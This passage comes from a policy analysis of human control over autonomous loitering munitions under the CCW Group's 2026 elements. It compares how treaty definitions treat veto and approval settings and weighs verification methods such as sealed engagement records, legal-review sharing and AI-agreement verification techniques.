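Under the new default, the ten proposals that the operator has no time to examine in the first ten minutes lapse instead of ending in a strike. Proposals also lapse if the link is jammed, which prevents a strike but lets the tanks escape.

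The number of wrongful strikes depends largely on how the operator uses the button. For each false match that reaches the screen, an operator who recognises nine in ten such errors would allow 0.1 wrongful strikes on average. An operator who approves everything would allow one, the same number as if nobody ever used the veto. An officer under orders to destroy as many vehicles as possible might well approve 20 targets in ten minutes, and the result on the ground would be the same as in the first version.

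Yet the change may take the munition out of the category of LAWS. Paragraph 25 of the Group's report covers a weapon that can attack "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under the veto setting, an attack needs no human action, so the munition is covered. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which Lundgren and Wood quote, also includes it, since the definition expressly covers weapons whose operators can override them. But under the approval setting, an attack requires a human act, and the operator has arguably determined the specific target.

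The reclassification isn't certain, because paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. If the veto setting remains in the menu, the munition can still attack without anyone's intervention and could count as a LAWS whatever setting the army used that day. The army could reply that paragraph 25 also excludes weapons when the personnel have determined the specific target, and that this exclusion depends on what people did in this attack. The understandings the Chair recorded don't settle which argument is correct for a weapon with two settings. The army would have a much better case if the manufacturer had removed the veto setting from the software, although a later update could restore it.

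The American definition could give a different answer. In the wording Sari quotes, it treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. An order can more easily establish what a weapon is intended to do than what it is unable to do. If a munition could attack with or without an operator's approval, but the army's rules allowed it to attack only with approval, it might therefore be semi-autonomous under the American definition but a LAWS under the Geneva one.

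Where the setting is stored also matters, because paragraph 25 covers components that operate together. If the approval step exists only in the ground station, connecting the same 20 munitions to another station could bring them back into the category, even if the munitions are unchanged.

Software could also make the switch. Suppose the station returns to the veto setting whenever more than five proposals are waiting, so as not to lose targets. The operator would lose the power to withhold approval when there was least time to use a veto. Human Rights Watch had urged the Group to keep assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and those assurances might have prevented this. Türkiye would probably call the switch an autonomous function that the commander had authorised beforehand.

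If the munition no longer falls within the category, the Group's provisions on control, area and duration do not apply to it, even if the operator approves a target every 30 seconds without looking.

The table is based on the starting rate of 120 proposals an hour. The verdicts show how the deployment itself fares under each reading, whether or not the munition still counts as a LAWS.

| Reading | With a veto | With approval | Facts that decide the verdict |
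|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the life cycle | Passes if any stage is enough; doubtful if every stage counts | The same, but with a stronger last stage if the operator examines targets | Test conditions, legal review, training, the commander's settings |
| Control in the particular attack | Fails, because half of the first 20 targets go unexamined | Passes if the operator examines each target before approving it; fails if approval is automatic in practice | Interface, number of munitions per operator, lost-link setting, logs |
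| Control as a means to IHL compliance | Open; depends on expected harm and feasible precautions | Open, but easier to defend if the operator catches errors | Survey, traffic, error rate in local conditions, orders, training |
| National discretion | Passes if the army's orders permit it | Passes if the army's orders permit it | Orders, and logs showing whether the unit followed them |

### Who could see the deciding facts

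A villager at the edge of the area could count the munitions overhead and time how long they stayed. After a strike, investigators could photograph the wreckage and establish that the burnt-out vehicle was a bus. This evidence would help show that something had gone wrong and might be enough to challenge the army's account of its precautions. It wouldn't show whether the operator had approved the attack, missed the chance to veto it or lost the link to the munition.

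| Fact | Who could normally see it | What it could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | The commander, headquarters and their legal advisers | Whether the operator followed them |
| Interface | Operators, instructors, the manufacturer and perhaps foreign customers | Which setting the unit used that day |
| Settings | The operator and the technicians at the ground station | Whether the operator examined the targets |
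| Training | The unit, its instructors and the defence ministry | How the operator behaved under pressure |
| Logs | The unit, and headquarters if the station transmits them | What the operator understood |

An enemy that recovers an unexploded munition may find no trace of the approval step if that step exists only in the ground station. The manufacturer knows which settings are available but not necessarily which one the army chose. Even the operator may not know how the munition behaved after its link failed.

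Of these facts, the logs are the best evidence of human control in a particular attack. If they show 20 approvals in ten minutes, each within four seconds of the image appearing, it is hard to believe that the operator assessed every target. Approvals after a full minute would be stronger evidence of assessment, though the operator might have spent that minute on the radio. The timings would matter much less to a government that asks only whether its orders permitted quick approvals.

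Some of the facts that decide whether the weapon passes are harder to check because they depend on the software. To find out whether the 0.5 per cent applies to local farm vehicles, an outsider might need the software's training images or a chance to test it on new ones. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the Group adopted its report that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. An army could accept the report on that understanding and still withhold these facts.

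Suppose the army shows an inspector everything, including the orders, both settings, the test reports and a complete log. The log shows that the unit used the veto setting, that the operator examined ten of the first 20 targets, and that one munition destroyed a civilian lorry. The inspector may still be unable to say whether there was enough human control, because the answer depends on the reading. If humans must exercise control in the particular attack, the ten unexamined targets are a failure. If each state may decide how much control is enough, they may be irrelevant. If the test is compliance with humanitarian law, the inspector must also know what the commander expected and could have prevented.

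An inspector must know which reading applies before the inspection, even with tools that could reveal the hidden facts, because the reading determines what to ask for. Test reports are central to life-cycle control, but they can't prove that anyone checked a particular lorry. An army claiming national discretion might hand over its orders and consider the inspection finished.

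## Ways of checking compliance and their limits

States have agreed on very few ways to check compliance with rules on autonomous weapons. Under the 2026 elements, each government reviews its own weapons and investigates its own forces. Neither the earlier drafts nor the Chair's account of the adopted text provides for inspectors, mandatory declarations or a body to hear complaints.

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes most fully how states would check their own compliance. Under the draft, states should review new weapons, train the people who use them and provide interfaces that operators can understand. They also "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated humanitarian law.

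"Internal" means that a state investigates itself, and not every delegation thought this was enough. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Peru could accept a broader reference to "effective mechanisms". Ukraine's delegate said that the duty to suppress and investigate violations is not exclusively a matter of a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique preferred to let each state decide how its mechanism would work. Hankyoreh 21 did not list this provision among the deletions from the final report, so it probably survived in some form. When the Chair presented the report, he said only that it contained "measures related to responsibility and accountability", according to the United Nations transcript.

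Outside checks are harder because one of the known deletions removed a draft commitment not to manufacture or stockpile LAWS that no one can use lawfully. Under that commitment, inspectors could have looked for production and stockpiles in peacetime. Under a rule that applies only to use, they have much less to examine until a war begins.

### Reports, consultations and inspections in other treaties

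The CCW already has a fuller model in Amended Protocol II, its 1996 rules on landmines and booby-traps. Article 13 requires parties to meet every year and to report annually on subjects including the training of their forces, their legislation and the steps taken to meet the Protocol's technical requirements. They discuss these reports at the annual conference. Article 14 requires parties to set criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of the Protocol, and to consult one another about problems in applying it. In 2006 the CCW's parties agreed on similar reporting and consultation for the whole Convention, and set up a pool of experts that parties can ask for help.

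None of this lets an outsider visit a military base without permission. But China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all accepted Amended Protocol II, and none has joined the stricter Ottawa Treaty, also called the Mine Ban Treaty.

| Treaty | What states submit | Who examines it | Access to sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW Amended Protocol II | Annual reports on training, legislation, technical requirements and mine clearance | The other parties | Only with the state's consent |
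| Mine Ban Treaty | Annual reports that include the types and numbers of mines in stock | The other parties; campaigners compare the reports with their own research | A fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, which a majority of parties can authorise |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations of weapons and of relevant chemical plants | A permanent organisation with its own inspectors | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections at short notice |

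The Chemical Weapons Convention has by far the strongest verification system. Its inspectors can take a sample and identify a nerve agent from its chemistry, whatever the owner says about its purpose. They verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, finishing in 2023, but they depended heavily on honest declarations. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, experts kept finding gaps in its declaration. No party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation that inspectors failed to confirm would embarrass the accuser.

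The Mine Ban Treaty relies more on publicity than on inspections. Its parties sent no fact-finding missions in the first 25 years. But in 2013, after reports by journalists and campaigners, Yemen acknowledged that mines had been laid in violation of the treaty in 2011. Reporting and outside research can therefore lead to an admission without inspectors, at least from a government willing to make one.

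Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a majority vote of the states parties can authorise a fact-finding mission. If a protocol on autonomous weapons followed the CCW's usual practice of consensus, the accused state could block an inquiry into its own conduct.

### Sharing legal reviews

If a state shared the result of a legal review, other governments could read why its lawyers considered a weapon lawful, and under what conditions. Their own lawyers could see whether the reviewers had considered what the weapon does when it loses its radio link, or whether it was tested only in a desert.

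The December draft was less demanding. It encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality, so a state could describe its procedure without disclosing its verdict on any weapon. Australia described its procedure this way in a 2018 working paper. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom's delegate said the particular value of the legal-review provision lay in this exchange, which could build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply.

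Exchanging information about review procedures alone would still be useful, because governments can't tell from a state's treaty membership whether it reviews its weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires reviews, but Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones.

A government that wanted to mislead others could share only its most careful review. It could also remove the test results, or review a weapon in a safer configuration than the one its forces later use. Networked weapons make this easier because, as Sari noted in EJIL: Talk!, their components may change from one engagement to the next. A reviewer may therefore never have examined the combination that carried out a particular strike.

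States could learn more from one another, without disclosing anything about their arsenals, by reviewing the same fictional weapon, for instance one from the scenarios of Persi Paoli and colleagues. If one government approved a munition that no one could recall after launch and another rejected it, each would learn how the other interprets human control, but not whether the other follows that interpretation in war.

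### Declaring doctrine and training

Annual reports under Amended Protocol II could serve as a template for declarations on autonomous weapons. A state might submit its training syllabus and its rules on who may launch such weapons, how many one operator may supervise, how long a weapon may search for targets and what it must do if communications fail. Other governments would look for missing rules and compare each declaration with the previous year's.

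Some countries already publish part of this information. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for example, sets out who must approve a weapon and what its designers must provide for. China discloses much less. A common format would make omissions easier to see. If a state left the line on lost communications blank, it could expect to be asked why.

A declaration shows what a government says it has ordered its forces to do. Secret annexes and wartime waivers can change the orders without changing the published text. Observers at military exercises could partly test whether forces follow a declaration. European states have long invited one another to observe large exercises under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. An observer who saw one soldier supervising 20 munitions would have good reason to doubt a declaration that set the limit at five. But an army could follow its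 published rules while observers are present and break them after they leave.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes such steps as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, think it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. States can begin transparency measures before they agree on a definition or a prohibition. But without an agreed prohibition, a state can comply fully with these measures without restricting which weapons it uses.

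### Demonstrating the operator's interface

A foreign team can't tell from doctrine whether an operator has a real opportunity to stop an attack. It would need to be at a ground station during a simulated mission. The team could present several targets at once, cut the radio link and include a bus among the tanks. It would time how long each image stayed on the screen and note what happened if nobody pressed a button.

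Such a demonstration would show whether the system attacks by default or waits for approval, and whether a trained operator could keep up. The host could keep its real sensor data secret by using simulated images, but visitors would then learn little about how well the weapon recognises targets.

States have demonstrated weapons to rivals before. Under the START treaty of 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States exhibited missiles and bombers so that the other side's inspectors could learn to tell the types apart. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder case under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, although they looked identical from outside. Experts developed equipment that distinguished the two missiles by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

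Two ground stations with different settings look identical, and no instrument can detect the difference from outside. An army could demonstrate a version that waits for human approval and install one that doesn't the next day. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same difficulty with AI models, where a verifier must make sure that the model being evaluated is the one in use. They suggest running the evaluation in a protected area of a chip, where only code that both sides have approved can run, and checking that the same model runs there during deployment.

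Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a weapon's software when it is demonstrated, then compare it with fingerprints of the software in stations chosen at random. This would expose a simple swap of software if the inspectors could return and the hardware accurately reported what it was running. An army would be unlikely to let them in during a war. Frequent legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, and unless the army declared each one, inspectors could not tell a repair from a violation.

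### Sealed records of each engagement

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a way to keep engagement records secret while making them hard to falsify later. They wrote the working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. The state would record each engagement, keep the record, and give an international treaty organisation only a hash, a short code that software calculates from the record.

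Nobody can reconstruct the record from its hash, but anyone who later receives the full record can calculate the hash again. If the state has altered even one pixel or one second in the meantime, the two codes will differ. For the loitering munition, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The ground station saves the image on the operator's screen, the time it appeared, the setting in use, the condition of the radio link and the operator's response.
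2. The station calculates a hash, which the army sends to the organisation within an agreed time.
3. After a disputed strike, the organisation asks for the record from that time and place.
4. The army gives the record to a small group of vetted investigators, who recalculate the hash and compare it with the one on file.

If the record matches the hash, this proves that the army has not changed the record since it sent the hash. A shorter deadline for sending the hash makes the record more trustworthy, because an army with only an hour has little time to discover that it hit a bus and invent an approval. Like any log, the record would show when the operator pressed the button but not what the operator understood.

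A match also doesn't prove that the record was accurate. A technician could program the station to press its own "approve" button and log this as a human response. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself can make the chip report a false location. Someone with the key to an engagement recorder could forge its records in much the same way.

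The simplest evasion is to leave out the recorder. If an army launches munitions from an undeclared station, the organisation receives no hash and has no reason to ask for one. But if investigators can attribute a strike to that army, the missing hash would be suspicious. The army might blame jamming, which could plausibly explain why the munition didn't send its last images, but not why the whole mission has no launch record.

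Armed forces would have a legitimate worry about sending even the hashes, since a burst of them would reveal when an offensive had begun. A state could instead combine each day's hashes into a single code and send only that. It could still prove later that a particular record was in the day's batch without revealing the others. However, sending one code a day would leave more time to falsify records than sending each hash immediately.

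Inspectors could also find violations that nobody had complained about by checking records at random. Suppose one engagement in 20 went ahead without the required approval. Inspectors who opened 50 random records from a large archive would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only one engagement in 1,000 lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore better for finding frequent violations than rare ones, and it can't reveal engagements missing from the archive.

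Article 9 of Amended Protocol II requires forces to record where they lay mines, keep the records during the conflict and use them afterwards to protect civilians. This is a modest precedent, in that states have accepted that they must document the use of a weapon while fighting and disclose some of the information later. The precedent is limited because minefield records mainly help people to clear mines, while an engagement record might be used to convict the officer who kept it.

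The 2026 elements offer little support for such a system. They no longer mention traceability, and the United Kingdom's delegate did not take that term to mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. On that reading, a log could have met the standard without recording who approved the strike.

### Investigating a strike

Investigators who reach the site of a strike can do some of their work without the attacker's cooperation, such as collecting fragments, identifying the weapon's model from its parts, interviewing witnesses and comparing videos with satellite images. UN panels and commissions of inquiry already do this. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, set up under Additional Protocol I, led a forensic investigation in 2017 into an explosion that killed a paramedic with an international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine. The commission can normally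 act only with the consent of the states concerned.

Wreckage alone would not show what the operator did. If recordings of radio traffic showed that the area was being jammed at the time, the munition must have steered itself. But it might have been following a bus that an operator had selected before the link failed, and the physical evidence would be the same if the munition had selected the bus itself.

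For example, it is still disputed whether Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked without an operator. Investigators would need the mission settings or an intact engagement record to settle the question.

An army can also hinder an investigation by shelling the site, collecting the debris or using parts in its weapons that anyone can buy. Investigators would learn more from a captured munition than from wreckage, but the army that captured it has a motive to accuse the enemy. Samples would need a documented chain of custody, and preferably examination by laboratories in several countries.

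### Limits that an outsider can measure

States could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting weapons' physical features. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 30 minutes cannot travel more than 50 kilometres, whatever its software does. If its sensor covers a strip one kilometre wide, it can search at most 50 square kilometres. States would declare a weapon's speed and fuel capacity, and inspectors could measure them on a sample weapon or estimate them from a captured one.

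Amended Protocol II again provides a model. Its technical rules set failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and with a backup that deactivates the mine, no more than one in 1,000 may still function after 120 days. Engineers can test a batch of mines against these limits without assessing the judgement of the soldiers who fire them.

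Fuel and timers limit how long a weapon can search, but they don't restrict what it attacks. An army could fit a larger battery after an inspection, or launch ten short-range munitions instead of one long-range munition. A limit on endurance would also affect munitions that a person guides throughout the flight, so states that use them would object.

A counting rule could deal with weapons with two settings. Under SALT II, a 1979 agreement that never entered into force, every missile of a type that either side had tested with multiple independently aimed warheads counted as carrying them. States could similarly count every munition of a given model as autonomous once anyone had tested or sold it with a setting that attacks without approval. Paragraph 25 would fit such a rule fairly well because it emphasizes what a system is "capable of" doing. However, the rule would include munitions whose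 owners only ever use them with a person choosing each target. It would also miss a model if software added the autonomous setting and nobody had tested or sold the model with it.

The two additional limits that the ICRC proposed would simplify investigations in a different way. Under existing law, an investigator who finds a burnt-out bus must ask whether soldiers were using it and what the attacker knew. If states restricted LAWS to objects that are military by nature, an autonomous attack on a bus would break the rule whoever was inside. A ban on target profiles that represent people would make the victim's status less important. In both cases, the hardest part would still be proving that the weapon, and not a person, had chosen the target.

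### Methods from research on AI agreements

Two recent studies examined how rival governments might check each other's development of advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) considered how to locate AI chips, show that a data centre is not training a very large model, and make sure that evaluations use the right model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could give some assurance if the others failed.

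Three of the layers depend on hardware. Security features in the chips would log what the chips do, devices on network cables would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

| Method | Use for AI development | Use for autonomous weapons |
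|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Locates large computing facilities | Poor, because a munition needs only a small processor |
| Power sensors and network devices | Check whether a data centre's declared work matches its activity | Possible for targeting software on a central server, but not for a munition in flight |
| Security features in chips | Record which software ran | Could protect engagement records and identify software versions |
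| Evaluation in protected hardware | Tests an authentic model without revealing it | Could test target recognition if the same software then runs in the weapon |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Reveal hidden projects or false declarations | Carry over almost unchanged |

The hardware layers work because advanced AI development happens at a large scale. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. Such projects use a lot of electricity, and their chips come from a narrow supply chain. Software that distinguishes a tank from a bus can run on far less hardware, and an engineer can copy it to hundreds of munitions in an afternoon. A state might therefore comply fully with an agreement on data centres while fielding any number of autonomous weapons.

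Networked weapons are a partial exception. If a server far from the battlefield classifies targets and sends them to launchers, a monitoring device beside the server might show whether a person approved the targets before they were sent. Few armed forces would let a rival install such a device, and an attack on the server would give its owner a reason to move the software into the munitions.

The personnel methods look more useful because operators and programmers know things that satellites cannot see. A technician could report that the station had switched to automatic approval whenever the queue grew too long. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A witness would be hard to find in a small, highly disciplined unit that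 believes in its mission. In many countries, the witness would also risk prosecution for revealing military secrets.

Interviews have a similar weakness, since participants can agree on a story beforehand. But inspectors could question operators separately about a lost link or a recent software update, and use any inconsistencies to decide where to look next.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the technical approaches they examined need years of research and development, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, for example. To check human control of an autonomous weapon in the same way, an inspector would have to stand beside the operator during an attack, which is when access matters most and when armies are least likely to permit it.

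### Which reading each method can test

The methods produce evidence about different things, and how useful each one is depends on what a state means by human control.

| Reading | Most useful evidence | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the life cycle | Legal reviews, test reports and training records | Whether anyone could influence a particular attack |
| Control in the particular attack | Engagement records, together with an interface demonstration | Whether the operator understood the target |
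| Control as a means to IHL compliance | A strike investigation, the commander's planning records and the engagement record | What harm the commander really expected, if the planning records are incomplete |
| National discretion | Doctrine, orders and logs showing that the unit followed them | Whether the orders required enough control |

Life-cycle control is the easiest interpretation to check in peacetime, because the relevant documents exist before a war and states can share parts of them. Checking control in a particular attack requires the most intrusive evidence, but a sealed record could establish fairly precise facts, such as whether an operator had approved the target and how much time they had.

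Compliance with humanitarian law is partly a judgement about reasonableness. If a sealed record shows that a commander expected one civilian vehicle to be at risk and went ahead, an investigator can confirm the estimate, but two qualified lawyers may still disagree about whether the harm was excessive. The CCW has no judges or rules on the burden of proof, which courts use to handle such disagreements.

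Physical limits, such as those on fuel or running time, don't fully match any of the readings of human control. Inspectors would check fuel or a timer as a stand-in for control because these are easier to measure. A munition with only ten minutes of fuel could pass inspection and still attack a civilian vehicle before the fuel ran out. Baker and colleagues make a related point about AI development: confirming that a project obeyed a technical rule does not establish that the rule addresses the danger.

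### Secrecy, software and the case for partial checks

Sceptics can argue that verification would achieve very little. Armies keep their sensors, software and tactics secret because an enemy could use the information to deceive them. Türkiye has already denied any duty to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Even a state that shared both could install different software afterwards. For years, an army could keep its whole fleet set to require human approval and pass every check, then switch to automatic attacks on the first day of a war.

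Fujimoto and Benz support the technical half of this argument. They write that past arms control relied on physical measurements that trained experts could validate against objective standards, and that AI systems have no equivalent. Researchers are studying the internal structure of neural networks to work out what they have learned, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors with partial access to a model are unlikely to agree on what it will do if specialists with full access can't.

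The objection is persuasive against any promise to prove that a state has no autonomous weapons, but weaker against checks on how forces have behaved. An authentic record of what the operator saw and pressed would be enough for an inspector to establish whether a person approved a particular strike, even without understanding the network that proposed it. That record would cover the human part of the system, which is the part the rules address.

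Secrecy is also less of a barrier than the objection assumes. Hashes reveal very little about the records, and if a dispute arises, a small panel can examine one record without publishing it. A state can still refuse to hand over the record, but the rules can attach a penalty to refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Under a voluntary system, a refusal would carry no such penalty.

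Whether partial checks are enough depends on how much a violator could gain. Even a small chance of missing a hidden nuclear arsenal may be intolerable. One unapproved strike by a loitering munition can be a grave crime, but it rarely decides a war, so a moderate chance of discovery afterwards might deter some commanders. But if one side suddenly switched its whole fleet to attacking without approval, and this gave it a decisive advantage under heavy jamming, a report six months later would do little to help the losing side.

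National authorities could obtain evidence that foreign inspectors can't. A military prosecutor or an inspector general may have the legal power to seize logs and question operators under oath. Amended Protocol II already requires penal sanctions for certain violations, and a protocol on LAWS could make it an offence to disable the recorder or falsify its contents. This would be easier to prove than a disproportionate attack because the prosecutor would not have to show what the commander had expected. But in a country where prosecutors answer to the leaders who ordered the violation, the offence would rarely be prosecuted.

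The CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have made such weapons a normal part of its arsenal. That is encouraging, though armies may have found them less useful than other weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks a system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous weapons resemble biological weapons in that many armed forces badly want what the technology offers.

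Inspections don't guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear warheads, had far better verification than any available for autonomous weapons, yet it expired in February 2026. The Group has until 2028 to develop an instrument. Its easiest step would be to require annual reports on reviews and doctrine, since the main military powers already accept similar duties for mines. Sealed records would provide much better evidence of control over an attack, but states would first have to agree on what the operator's screen must show, how long the operator needs to look at it, and who may open the record after an attack hits civilians.
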